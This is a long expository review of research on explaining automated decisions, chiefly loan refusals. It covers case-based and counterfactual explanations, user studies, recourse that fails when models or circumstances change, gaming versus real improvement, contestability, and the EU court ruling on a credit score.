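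Researchers in case-based reasoning have contrary results, although they were not replying to Dodge. Their standard example is a 2003 experiment in which Cunningham and colleagues explained predictions about whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving. People found the predictions more convincing when the explanation was a similar case than when it was a rule.

Twenty years later, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, used the same task to compare ways of presenting cases. Their system actually decided by finding similar cases, so it met Dodge's condition. They analysed the answers of 89 people, most with a background in science or technology, who each rated 12 explanations on five-point scales for goodness, convincingness and trust. How the cases were presented accounted for 5% to 7% of the variation in ratings. None of the four versions had a negative average rating,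 and people were content with just the most similar case, with or without a summary of what it had in common with the new one.

Adding the nearest unlike neighbour lowered convincingness ratings by about 0.3 points compared with showing only the most similar case, even though a pair of cases with opposite outcomes reveals more about the decision boundary than a single case does. About half of the system's predictions in this study were wrong, so people often had good reason not to be convinced.

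Gates and colleagues did not test what participants understood or include an explanation without cases. Their results support the claim that people accept cases as explanations, which is compatible with most of Dodge's criticisms of such explanations.

### Preferences depend on the decision

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 people in the United States to rank six explanations of a single decision. Each person read one of six scenarios, which included a refused loan, a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation. Overall, they preferred a complete list of the reasons, without any comparison. Their last choice was a case-based explanation that mentioned only how the person in the scenario differed from a similar person with the same outcome.

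People ranked the explanations differently for the loan refusal, preferring the counterfactual and a comparison with a customer whose application had succeeded. That comparison resembles the nearest unlike neighbour, which made ratings worse in the drink-driving study. The results may differ because a refused applicant wants to know what successful applicants have, while someone judging whether a prediction is right may find an opposite example unsettling.

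In written comments, 14 participants disliked any comparison with other people, while 17 liked being compared with people who were typical or similar to them.

Counterfactuals chosen in the usual way, by smallest distance, also don't always match the ones people prefer. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 20 online workers in which the two matched in only 64% of cases. The paper's own model of how people choose, based on a further study, predicted preferences with 84% accuracy.

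### Predicting the next decision

Warren and colleagues tested what people had learned about a decision rule by asking 127 participants to predict the answers of an imaginary app that judged whether someone was over the drink-driving limit. The app applied a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, sex, and whether the stomach was full or empty. Participants made predictions for 40 people, seeing the correct answer after each one, and then for another 40 without feedback.

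During the first 40, one group also saw counterfactuals, for example that John was over the limit after 4 units but would have been under it after 3. A second group saw causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units." The third group saw only the result.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (total) | Trust (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
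| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group scored 4.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only results, a significant but small advantage. That is a little over half of the standard deviation, the typical spread between participants. The paper gives an effect size of 0.22 standard deviations, which doesn't match its own averages. Half the people were over the limit, so guessing between the two answers would have scored about 50%. Even after seeing dozens of counterfactuals, participants were wrong more than a third of the time.

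People who got counterfactuals were more satisfied than those who got causal explanations, by about 0.8 standard deviations, and trusted the app more, by about 0.9, although the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Those who saw only results were about as satisfied as those who got counterfactuals, despite having learned less. Asking applicants whether an explanation helped them is therefore a poor way to measure whether it did.

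The type of feature mattered more than the type of explanation. In the final 40 predictions, participants did almost one standard deviation better when the question drew their attention to sex rather than weight. In every group, they improved with practice on sex and stomach fullness, which each have two values, but not on units, weight or time. Methods for generating counterfactuals generally treat two-valued and numerical features alike, but if this result carries over to loans, an applicant will learn more easily from "with a guarantor" than from "with an income of £37,500".

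Warren and colleagues review earlier experiments that found similarly modest benefits. In one, several kinds of explanation helped people predict what a system would do better than no explanation, but explanations of what would happen under other conditions were not much better than the rest. In two others, people were less accurate when reasoning about changes to the input than when predicting an output. An applicant trying to work out how much more they need to earn faces the harder task of reasoning about changes to the input.

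A counterfactual might be improved by giving a range of values instead of a single point. The bank could say, "You would have got the loan with any income from £37,500 to £50,000 and any debt up to £5,000." Every combination in that range scores at least 60, so the range describes much more of the rule than one point does.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested such ranges with 236 people and a model that predicted house prices. Each person saw single-point counterfactuals, ranges, feature attributions or no explanation, then estimated the model's predictions for more houses without help. No group did significantly better than the others, so neither form of counterfactual measurably taught people how the model behaves.

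Another proposal, *Comparables XAI* (2026), combines cases with counterfactuals by linking an example to the new case through a series of changes. For our applicant and the approved neighbour with an income of 36 and a debt of 3, the first step would raise the income to 36, for a score of 57, and the second would cut the debt to 3, for a score of 63. These steps show how much each difference contributed, which plain cases don't. The paper reports that people gained a more accurate understanding from such steps.

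### Making better decisions with the model's help

A person who uses a model as an adviser should follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation that only makes the advice more persuasive helps when the model is right, but it also makes the person less likely to catch the model's mistakes.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared counterfactuals with similar cases on this outcome. They asked 288 people, few of whom had lending experience, to approve or refuse eight loan applications after eight practice rounds with feedback. One group worked without AI, and another saw only the model's prediction with its confidence and accuracy. Each of the other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation, which was either similar cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals.

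None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly at the researchers' preset threshold of p = 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), and the group that saw them had about 1.5 times the baseline group's odds of making a correct decision. Similar cases showed no sign of an effect.

A further, unplanned analysis took into account whether the model's prediction was right. Its coefficients imply that counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the model was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. If this result holds up, counterfactuals helped people spot the model's mistakes. But each participant made only eight decisions, and the paper's abstract presents the gain in accuracy more confidently than the planned test justifies.

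The same participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions, though they may have learned more from them than they realised. In the drink-driving study, by contrast, people liked counterfactuals more than their accuracy warranted.

The house-price experiment also tested how accurately people estimated the true price when they could see the model's prediction. People who also saw ranges were significantly more accurate than people who saw no explanation, while single-point counterfactuals and feature attributions gave no significant improvement. On the scale of the paper's statistical model, error fell by 0.164 with ranges, 0.123 with single points and 0.097 with attributions. Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are superior, but they found no significant difference between the three types of explanation.

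People who had seen ranges were also more willing to let the model estimate a price for them. This tended to help, because they made larger errors on their own. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, the groups no longer differed, and most people relied on the model.

Cases have a mixed record as decision aids. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested explanations by rule and by example in a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Neither improved people's performance, and both seemed to persuade them to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Cau and Spano describe an earlier stock-trading experiment in which people followed a model's wrong but high-confidence predictions more often with examples than with rules or feature attributions. They also cite an experiment on predicting incomes in which people were more accurate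 with examples than without AI when the model was right.

Experts can react differently from online volunteers, but the results of the one small study of specialists were little more encouraging. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues built a prototype-based model that estimates the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, and tested it with ten sonographers. Seeing the model's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the prototypes reduced it to 14.3, which was not a significant improvement, and some sonographers did worse with the explanations than without them.

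### What people come to believe about the internal state

Fairness ratings, predictions and assisted decisions don't show what people believe about how a model gets from its input to its output. Even someone who could predict every answer from the drink-driving app might still think it uses a formula, a table of limits or records of past drinkers.

Case-based explanations may give people a false picture of how a model works. One participant in the 2019 study of reoffending called a prediction unfair on the grounds that the system had compared the defendant with only 22 identical people. In fact, the model had added up weights learned from more than 4,000 records, and the 22 people appeared only in the explanation. We can't tell from one comment how common this mistake is, but the format encourages it. The explanation that Binns and colleagues wrote for Sarah opened by saying that the decision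 was "based on thousands of similar cases", which would hardly be accurate for a bank that uses a formula.

Counterfactuals can mislead too. One of Binns and colleagues' participants concluded from the exact figures that the computer was using arbitrary cut-offs. Similarly, an applicant who reads about an income of £37,500 may assume that the bank has a minimum income. It doesn't, since someone with an income of £30,000 and no debt gets the loan. A prediction test would reveal this mistake, because the mistake is about the decision rule. A researcher would have to ask participants how the model works to find the mistake about the 22 people.

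A direct experiment would be simple to run. The bank that uses a formula and the bank that compares applicants with two stored cases could both truthfully send our applicant the same letter about those cases. Half the participants would read the letter as coming from the first bank and half as coming from the second, without being told how either bank works. They would then say how they thought the bank had reached its decision. Participants could not tell the banks apart from identical letters, so if the letter persuaded them that the bank had compared the applicant with earlier cases, half of them would be wrong.

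## Whether following the advice leads to a better outcome

An applicant can misunderstand how a bank decides and still benefit from its letter, if following the advice gets them the loan. Suppose our applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 5, spends two years moving into better-paid work and reapplies with an income of 37.5. The score is now 60, which the letter said would be enough. But the bank has raised its threshold from 60 to 63 after a year with many defaults, so it refuses the applicant again.

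### When the model has changed

The applicant now needs an income of 39 (78 − 15 = 63). Clearing the debt would have failed too, and an applicant who had done that would have no debt left to reduce. Someone who had copied the nearest unlike neighbour, with an income of 36 and a debt of 3, would still get the loan with a score of 63. The two computed counterfactuals fail because they stop exactly at the old decision boundary.

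Lenders routinely retrain their models to keep up with changes in the data. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, cite studies in which even retraining on the same data invalidated earlier advice. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, tested seven methods designed to cope with such changes. They computed advice for a small neural network trained on German credit data, then checked whether it worked on a network trained on a related dataset. Advice from one method still worked every time, advice from four others worked between 68% and 76% of the time, and advice from the last two worked 42% and 34% of the time.

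### When another model would have done as well

Models that are equally accurate overall often disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity, so the bank's choice of its present model may be fairly arbitrary. Suppose the two other rules that fit the bank's letter predict repayment at least as well as the loan rule. One requires an income of at least 37.5, and the other requires an income at least 32.5 above the debt. If the applicant cleared the debt instead of raising their income, they would qualify only under the loan rule.

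*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) tested whether advice computed for one model also worked on others of similar accuracy, using two credit datasets. It compared two methods that look for the smallest change with one that looks for a profile resembling real data. Advice from the latter usually transferred better but required larger changes. Still, on one dataset, no more than about 15% of the advice computed for a linear model worked on random forests, which combine many decision trees.

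Realistic advice transfers better to other models, perhaps because it changes an applicant's record of late payments as well as other features. People whom the model correctly approved mostly paid on time. One of the smallest-change methods often left late payments as they were and altered something else, which was enough to get that particular model's approval. Following the realistic advice made the profile look more like those of people who repay, so other models trained on the same data were more likely to accept it.

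Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looked for a single action that satisfies a set of models. One test used 24 linear models of German credit data and limited the total change to two units, with each feature measured in standard deviations. Within that limit, an average of 92.5% of attempts to satisfy one model could succeed. Only 64.4% of people could satisfy every model using a different action for each, and 57.2% could do it with one action. Most people who had no common action therefore lacked one because they could not satisfy at least one model even on its own, and much less often because the models required conflicting changes. With a limit of five units, Jabbari's algorithm found a common action for 99.7% of people.

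Advice that works on 24 models can still fail on others. On US reoffending data, the algorithm's advice worked on all 24 linear models for 59.5% of people, but on all of 50 further models for only 30.5%. On a credit dataset, the figures were 100% and 0%. A rival method that accounts for a continuous range of models rather than a list scored 99% on the same 50 models.

### What a safety margin costs

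One way to guard against a range of models is to look for advice that works for every model within a set distance of the present one. ROAR, a method from 2021, does this by assuming a limit on how far the model's parameters can move. The table shows the effect on the loan rule when the applicant changes only their income and the threshold might rise by 3, each weight might move by 0.1, or both changes might happen.

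| What might change | Worst case for the applicant | Income needed | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2I − 3D ≥ 60 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| Threshold | 2I − 3D ≥ 63 | 39 | 9 |
| Weights | 1.9I − 3.1D ≥ 60 | 39.7 | 9.7 |
| Both | 1.9I − 3.1D ≥ 63 | 41.3 | 11.3 |

Complete protection against these small changes makes the required rise in income 50% larger. If the bank then doesn't change its rule, the applicant has earned £3,800 a year more than the loan required.

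The burden was greater in Ahmed and colleagues' benchmark, which compared 27 methods on four datasets, with up to 50 refused people per test. For a linear credit model, both ROAR and Wachter and colleagues' search always found advice that worked on the current model. But ROAR's changes were about four times as large and altered all 20 of the model's inputs instead of about eight.

No method was best overall, and results on one kind of model did not reliably predict results on another. LARR, the method whose advice always stayed valid after the network changed, also found valid advice for everyone with a linear model of reoffending, but it found none for a neural network trained on the same data.

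### When circumstances drift

Advice can also fail when the model stays the same, because other things about the applicant change before they reapply. For example, an income of 37.5 is too low if interest has raised the applicant's debt from 5 to 6.

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated this with loan applicants whose incomes followed a trend. They kept the model fixed and computed advice from data up to step 50 of the simulation. The table shows how often the advice worked then and later.

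| Kind of advice | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats features as independent | 92% | 46% | 13% |
| Causal, for the individual | 86% | 39% | 7% |
| Causal, for similar people | 92% | 54% | 15% |
| Causal, with a forecast of the trend | 82% | 89% | 72% |

The first three methods already included a small safety margin. With a margin ten times as large, the best of them reached 39% at step 100. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some trend can make the advice fail, so it is better to forecast the applicant's future situation and base the advice on that. The forecasting method recommended changes to income, the feature with the trend, while the others mostly did not. However, its results varied widely between runs, and on the reoffending data they got worse after step 70 because the method had underestimated the trend.

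The bank could give returning applicants new advice, but that advice would also take time to follow and might be out of date by the time they finished.

### When many people follow the same advice

König and colleagues study cases in which the advice itself causes the model or the world to change. Their example is a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned to associate good programmers with having a master's degree or being very active on GitHub, a website where people share code. The company could advise a rejected applicant to get the degree or to post code more often.

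Suppose a hiring model's explanations advise rejected applicants to get a computing degree or be more active on GitHub. Studying for the degree teaches people to program, so the degree should continue to predict skill. GitHub activity is easy to fake with a tool that posts something every day. If many applicants do this, activity will stop predicting skill, and a retrained model will give it no weight. Applicants who followed the advice to increase their activity will then be rejected again.

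König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the best possible retrained model accepts everyone whom the original model would accept after following the advice, no matter how many people in the new data followed it. They prove that advice is valid in this sense if, once the company knows a person's present features, learning whether that person followed its advice would not help it predict how good they are.

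The condition can fail in two ways. Advice may tell people to change an effect of the outcome, as with GitHub activity, which is normally a result of being a good programmer. More surprisingly, advice to change a genuine cause can also fail if the decision or the advice depended on such an effect. König and colleagues give an example with invented numbers, which works out as follows for 800 original applicants:

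1. Half of the 800 have a degree, and 220 of these 400 are qualified. That is 55%, so the model accepts everyone with a degree.
2. Among those without a degree, GitHub activity perfectly reveals who is qualified. The model rejects the inactive ones, who all have less personal drive than the people it accepts.
3. Another 200 people, rejected in the same way, get a degree and return. The degree helps some of them, but because of their low drive only about 36 are now qualified.
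4. The company retrains on all the data. Of 600 people with a degree, about 256 are qualified, or 43%. The new model rejects them all, including the 400 who had a degree from the start.

Advice to change causes is safe if we also assume that chance influences on the outcome are drawn again before the person returns. It is also safe in many common models where these influences stay the same and are added to, or multiplied by, the effects of the known causes.

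König and colleagues ran simulations, including one based on college admissions data, in which they retrained models on data where a third came from people who had followed advice. In the admissions simulation, these people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from ordinary counterfactuals or standard causal recourse, but did not fall when the advice targeted causes of good grades. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the experiment shows how badly advice can fail in that situation but not how common the situation is.

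### Changing the score without changing the outcome

The applicant could clear their debt, as advised, by borrowing £5,000 from a cousin to pay off the lender. The bank's records would then show no debt, the score would be 60, and the bank would approve the loan. But the applicant would still owe £5,000 and be no more likely to repay the bank.

If many applicants hide their debts to get a loan, this can harm applicants who don't. Suppose that 90% of applicants with an income of 30 and no debt repay their loans, compared with 70% of those with the same income and a debt of 5. If the two groups are the same size and both appear in the records as debt-free, the bank will see a repayment rate of 80%. A bank that requires 85% will start refusing everyone with an income of 30 and no recorded debt, including people who really have no debt.

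Researchers call this gaming, as opposed to improvement, which changes the outcome that the model is trying to predict. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, propose recommending only improvement. Both their method and standard causal recourse look for the cheapest action a, but they impose different conditions:

- Standard causal recourse: P(the model approves | x, the person does a) ≥ t
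- Improvement-focused recourse: P(the outcome is good | x, the person does a) ≥ t

Here x is the person's current features and t is the required probability, such as 90%. Borrowing from a cousin can meet the first condition but not the second. If the model is accurate, someone who meets the second condition will usually also be approved.

In simulations where applicants could game the model with less effort than real improvement would take, ordinary counterfactuals and standard causal recourse led to almost no real improvement. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* reports that its own method reliably led to improvement, and that retraining the model hardly affected how many people who followed its advice were approved. The recommended actions took more effort, though, because becoming a better borrower is harder than raising the model's score. The bank also needs a causal model of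 repayment, which it would not need just to predict how an action would change the applicant's score.

### Whether recourse makes decisions less accurate

Even when following the advice makes people more likely to repay, the bank may make more mistakes. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) proves this for the most accurate classifier possible. The proof assumes that the advice takes people only as far as the decision boundary, and that people there are as likely to repay as to default. The paper considers two extremes. In the compliant case, people who change their features become as likely to repay as others who already had those features. In the defiant case, their chance of repaying stays the same.

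Suppose a bank refuses 100 people who each have a 10% chance of repaying, and they all follow its advice.

| Situation | Bank's decision | Would repay | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | Refuses all 100 | 10 | 10 |
| After real improvement | Approves all 100 | 50 | 50 |
| After a change in the figures only | Approves all 100 | 10 | 90 |

The bank was fairly sure about these people when it refused them, but following the advice moves them to where it is least sure. Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is "not reliably beneficial" and needs rethinking.

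The last row clearly shows harm, but the middle row is harder to judge. Approving people with a 50% chance of repaying makes sense for a bank only if a repaid loan earns it as much as a default costs. In that case, the 50 repaid loans offset the 50 defaults, and the bank is no worse off than when it refused everyone. Forty more people are able to repay a loan, but 50 have one they can't repay. We can't judge from accuracy alone whether this is an improvement, and Fokkema and colleagues suggest studying cases in which the bank and its customers weigh mistakes differently.

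The result also assumes that the advice stops at the boundary. If the advice instead gave people a 90% chance of repaying, the bank would make about 10 wrong decisions among the 100, the same number as before. Aiming further past the boundary would also protect applicants against small changes to the model, but, as with the other safety margins, they would have to do more.

Fokkema and colleagues tested ten classifiers on census data with three methods of generating advice, assuming that people who followed the advice really improved. Average error rose in 28 of the 30 combinations of classifier and method. For the five neural networks, it rose from 15–16% to 25–38%. The researchers used a separate model to estimate people's outcomes after they followed the advice, because the true outcomes were unknown. Error can fall when the original classifier is poor, as it did for a linear model trained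 on artificial data whose classes no straight line could separate.

A bank that expects people to follow its advice might also change its rule in advance. Suppose everyone who is up to 15 points short will raise their score to reach the threshold. If the bank raises the threshold from 60 to 75, people who score between 60 and 75 will work their way up to it, and those below 60 will give up. The same people get loans as without the advice, but some have to work for a loan they would otherwise have got immediately. If they only game the score, the effort achieves nothing. If they really improve, they become safer borrowers, and the bank's decisions can become more accurate.

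### Who has to make the greater effort

A model can approve two groups at equal rates and still leave refused applicants in one group further from approval than those in the other. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, studied 9,195 US mortgages from 2018. The men and women had similar credit scores, and about 93% of each group avoided default. Among people whom a model would have refused, women were on average further from approval, even when the researchers trained the model to approve men and women at equal rates. Men in the data had higher incomes and larger loans, so the two groups started from different positions relative to the model's decision boundary.

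All these people had received a mortgage. The "refused" ones are those the model classified as too risky, and they may differ from applicants who were really refused. The gap also varied considerably between runs. Adding a penalty for unequal effort during training cut the gap by more than half with little loss of accuracy. A version that accounted for causal effects cut it by more than 90%, but with a greater loss of accuracy and higher expected losses for the lender.

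Such results depend on how researchers measure effort. Fang and colleagues list five plans for one person with an income of $92,000 to get approval, and all five require finding a co-borrower. One plan also requires about $7,000 more income and a credit score 14 points higher, while another requires about $99,000 more income and a score 6 points higher. Their measure gives the two plans nearly the same effort score, 0.1587 and 0.1602, but few people would consider them equally hard.

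Differences between groups also appear when advice has to satisfy several models. Using 24 linear models, Jabbari found a gap of 36.7 percentage points between the success rates of people under 40 and those aged 40 or over on one credit dataset. Allowing larger changes reduced this gap to 19.6 points, but on the reoffending data it widened the gap between men and women from 7.0 to 16.5 points. The estimates were often imprecise, and the paper reports only the size of each gap, not which group did worse.

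### The missing evidence from real applicants

These success and failure rates come from simulations or running models on altered records. None of the studies followed real people who received advice, acted on it and applied again. The results can show that a retrained model would refuse a recommended profile, but not how many applicants would attempt the change, manage it, or repay the loan.

Banks have some of the necessary data because people reapply after a refusal, but De Toni and colleagues note that these records are usually proprietary. They point out that EU law already lets approved researchers use data from large online platforms, and suggest extending such access to other fields. Researchers would also need to know what advice each applicant received, because an applicant who returns with a higher income may have been planning to change jobs anyway.

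## Whether the explanation lets a person contest the decision

Advice about the next application is of little use to someone who was wrongly denied a loan. That person needs what Huang and Grote call contestability, which means being given information that gives them grounds to demand that the bank withdraw or review its decision. The information has to justify a review, but it doesn't have to be enough to overturn the decision.

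An applicant who wants recourse accepts the refusal and asks how to get approved next time. The bank has no reason to object and may gain a customer. An applicant who contests the refusal suspects a mistake, and if they are right, the bank may lose trust or face a legal claim. Huang and Grote therefore call recourse cooperative and contesting adversarial. The distinction matters because the bank usually chooses what to explain.

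Contesting a decision also differs from asking whether the bank should use the model at all. The bank and its developers have to show that the model is reliable and fair across all applicants, while an applicant contesting a decision has to find the error in their own case. A model that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about that applicant. Huang and Grote assume that the model decides alone. If a loan officer decides with the model's advice, the applicant also needs to know how the officer used that advice, since an officer can misapply a good prediction or make up for a bad one.

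### Which mistakes a counterfactual can expose

Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. Suppose a lender uses the loan rule's score but adds 10 points for white applicants and 10 for men. A black woman with an income of 30 and a debt of 5 scores 45, and the lender refuses her.

| What changes | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to 37.5 | 60 | Approved |
| She is white | 55 | Refused |
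| She is a man | 55 | Refused |
| She is a white man | 65 | Approved |

If the lender tells her only that an income of £37,500 would have been enough, she gets correct advice and no hint of discrimination. The last row would give her strong grounds for a complaint, but she can't act on it as advice. Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual can't be expected to serve both purposes. People can't change most of the features that a decision must not depend on, such as race, sex and age, and recourse methods leave out unchangeable features by design.

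The two middle rows show why testing one feature at a time isn't enough. Ten suspect features with one alternative value each give 1,023 combinations to check.

As with the white law students, a standard search may return only counterfactuals that leave race unchanged, even when race affects the decision. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any true counterfactual in which changing a forbidden feature changes the decision, as long as the effect is robust enough to justify a review. This seems right, since the lender could otherwise keep race out of the explanation by measuring distance differently. Such a counterfactual shows how the model treated one person, so it doesn't prove discrimination against a whole group. The model may still have discriminated against that person even if approval rates are equal across groups.

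Sometimes a counterfactual is only part of what a person needs to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs with employers whose software took account of a personality test. Behm's discrimination complaint depended on the counterfactual that a better test result would have led to an interview. Behm also had to show that the disorder caused the poor result and didn't affect the work. Reports from earlier jobs helped show that it didn't affect the work, but another candidate with the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

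Discrimination is harder to expose if the model never receives the forbidden feature but uses proxies for it. The US Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as such proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If race is not one of the model's inputs, changing only an applicant's race cannot change the decision. The applicant would need evidence of how rent records differ between groups, which a single file does not contain.

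The second kind of mistake is a failure to generalise, where a pattern that holds for most people doesn't hold for the person the decision is about. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause anaemia. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual is useful because it reveals which pattern the model relied on, but Yaojun still needs enough medical knowledge to see why that pattern doesn't apply to him. The hospital can't reliably choose the most useful counterfactual for him, because that would require knowing where its model goes wrong.

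Counterfactuals are least useful against errors in data or computation. If our usual applicant has already paid off the debt recorded in the bank's file, the counterfactual about debt would reveal the mistake, but the bank may send only the one about income. Neither would reveal a programming error. If the bank had decided on a threshold of 45 and somebody typed 60, the applicant should have got the loan, but the counterfactual about £37,500 would still be true of the program the bank runs.

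Huang and Grote suggest checking for data errors more simply, by showing people their records and asking whether they are correct. Colorado will soon require something similar. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027 banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used in refusing them a loan, and give them a way to correct it.

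### When the decision-maker picks the explanation

When several counterfactuals are true, a bank can choose the one that suits it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a model that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of age. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. If the bank mentions only the debt and income, it gives usable advice but hides the main reason, and the applicant may never think to challenge the use of age.

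Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke fire regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had installed fountains along the walls instead of furniture and books. The tenants could even install fountains in their next flat. But this explanation would shift the responsibility onto them.

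The term "explanation hacking" comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses of their data until one gives a publishable result. P-hacking often produces false findings, but a conveniently chosen counterfactual is still true of the decision rule. Explanation hacking is therefore harder to catch, because an applicant who tests the bank's statement will find it correct.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want developers to record in advance how their method selects counterfactuals and what it assumes, so that auditors can check for bias. In their view, companies should keep to the method even when they dislike the result. Companies should also always explain the main reasons for a decision, and call any further advice a recommendation. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that they have no method for finding the main reasons, and that counterfactuals may not be the best way to find them.

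Huang and Grote reply that people need more than the main reason to contest a decision. Even if race was a minor factor, a person should be able to object if changing it alone would have reversed the decision. They propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model. The woman in the table could ask what would have happened to a white man with her income and debt. Behm could ask about the personality test in one query and race in another. People would no longer depend on the bank's choice of counterfactuals, and could use facts about themselves that the bank doesn't have.

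The bank would have to limit the number of queries, because the answers can reveal the model or private data. People could test their strongest suspicions first, or spread their queries across personal, behavioural and financial features. Many wouldn't know what to ask, just as a patient with headaches may not realise which recent change in their life is relevant. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge help them. This would cost money, might expose business secrets and could help well-placed people to game the model. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this is acceptable.

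Sullivan and Kasirzadeh oppose explaining decisions through this kind of live exploration, because users as well as companies could search through counterfactuals until they found one they liked. The danger seems much smaller when the applicant does the searching, because an applicant can't find a counterfactual in which changing race reverses the decision unless the decision rule makes that true. Someone just below the threshold might find that even a negligible effect of race reverses the decision, but Huang and Grote's robustness requirement is meant to deal with such cases. A bank could also combine the proposals by using a fixed method for its letters and still answering applicants' queries.

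### A refused phone contract

Both proposals assume that the company describes the model it actually used. A customer in Austria had good reason to doubt this, and the dispute went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, as *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*. The facts below come from the court's ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires.

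The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it didn't have to tell CK more because of a trade secret. It had already given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score, and that the company had broken the law.

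The ruling was final, but Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which now had to work out exactly what the company owed her. It appointed an expert, who listed four items as a minimum:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
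- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company gave CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information, so Dun & Bradstreet would have to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers.

CK needed a way to check because the information she had received contradicted the decision. According to that information, she had very good credit, but the real profile rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

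Under the loan rule, the applicant would receive the formula 2I − 3D and the values of its two terms in their case, 60 and −15, and could confirm that these add up to the score of 45. On the list, the person with an income of 31 and a debt of 6 should have a score of 44, and the person with 36 and 3 should have 63. If the list gave different scores, the bank must have used another formula or other data. A counterfactual alone doesn't let someone who can't run the model make this check.

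### What the Court required and what it only allowed

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues presented counterfactuals as offering people more protection than the GDPR envisaged. The Vienna court later asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR entitled CK to know. On 27 February 2025, the Court found that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can express their view of an automated decision and contest it.

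The explanation has to cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A company can't satisfy this by giving the person a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because most people wouldn't understand either. The company must explain its model even if the model is complex. The Court objected to formulas that people can't follow, so it might not reject one as short as the loan rule.

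The Court then said that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. This wording allows a national court to accept such an explanation, but doesn't oblige companies to provide one or guarantee that every counterfactual will be sufficient. The judgment also doesn't specify which variations a company must mention, so it offers little protection against explanation hacking. The Court notes in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that it interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court.

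The Court was firmer about the contradiction. If the real profile differed from the result the company gave CK, the company has to explain the difference. If she never received the real profile, she can demand it under her right of access to her own data. That right also lets people in the EU check whether their data are correct, so they don't have to rely on a counterfactual to reveal an error.

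### When the evidence is somebody else's file

The expert's list of scores would have contained other people's data, as does any explanation that uses real cases. If the bank tells our applicant about a refused person with an income of 31 and a debt of 6, the applicant might recognise a neighbour. Leaving out the name may not prevent this if the case includes an age, a job and a town. A case that shares more details with the applicant makes a better comparison, but the person may be easier to identify. A computed counterfactual mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't have to describe a real person.

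Yet real cases can be valuable evidence. Suppose the records show that another applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5 got the loan. The loan rule gives identical applicants the same decision, so the bank must have recorded something wrongly, changed its rule or made an exception. A counterfactual computed from the loan rule couldn't reveal this discrepancy.

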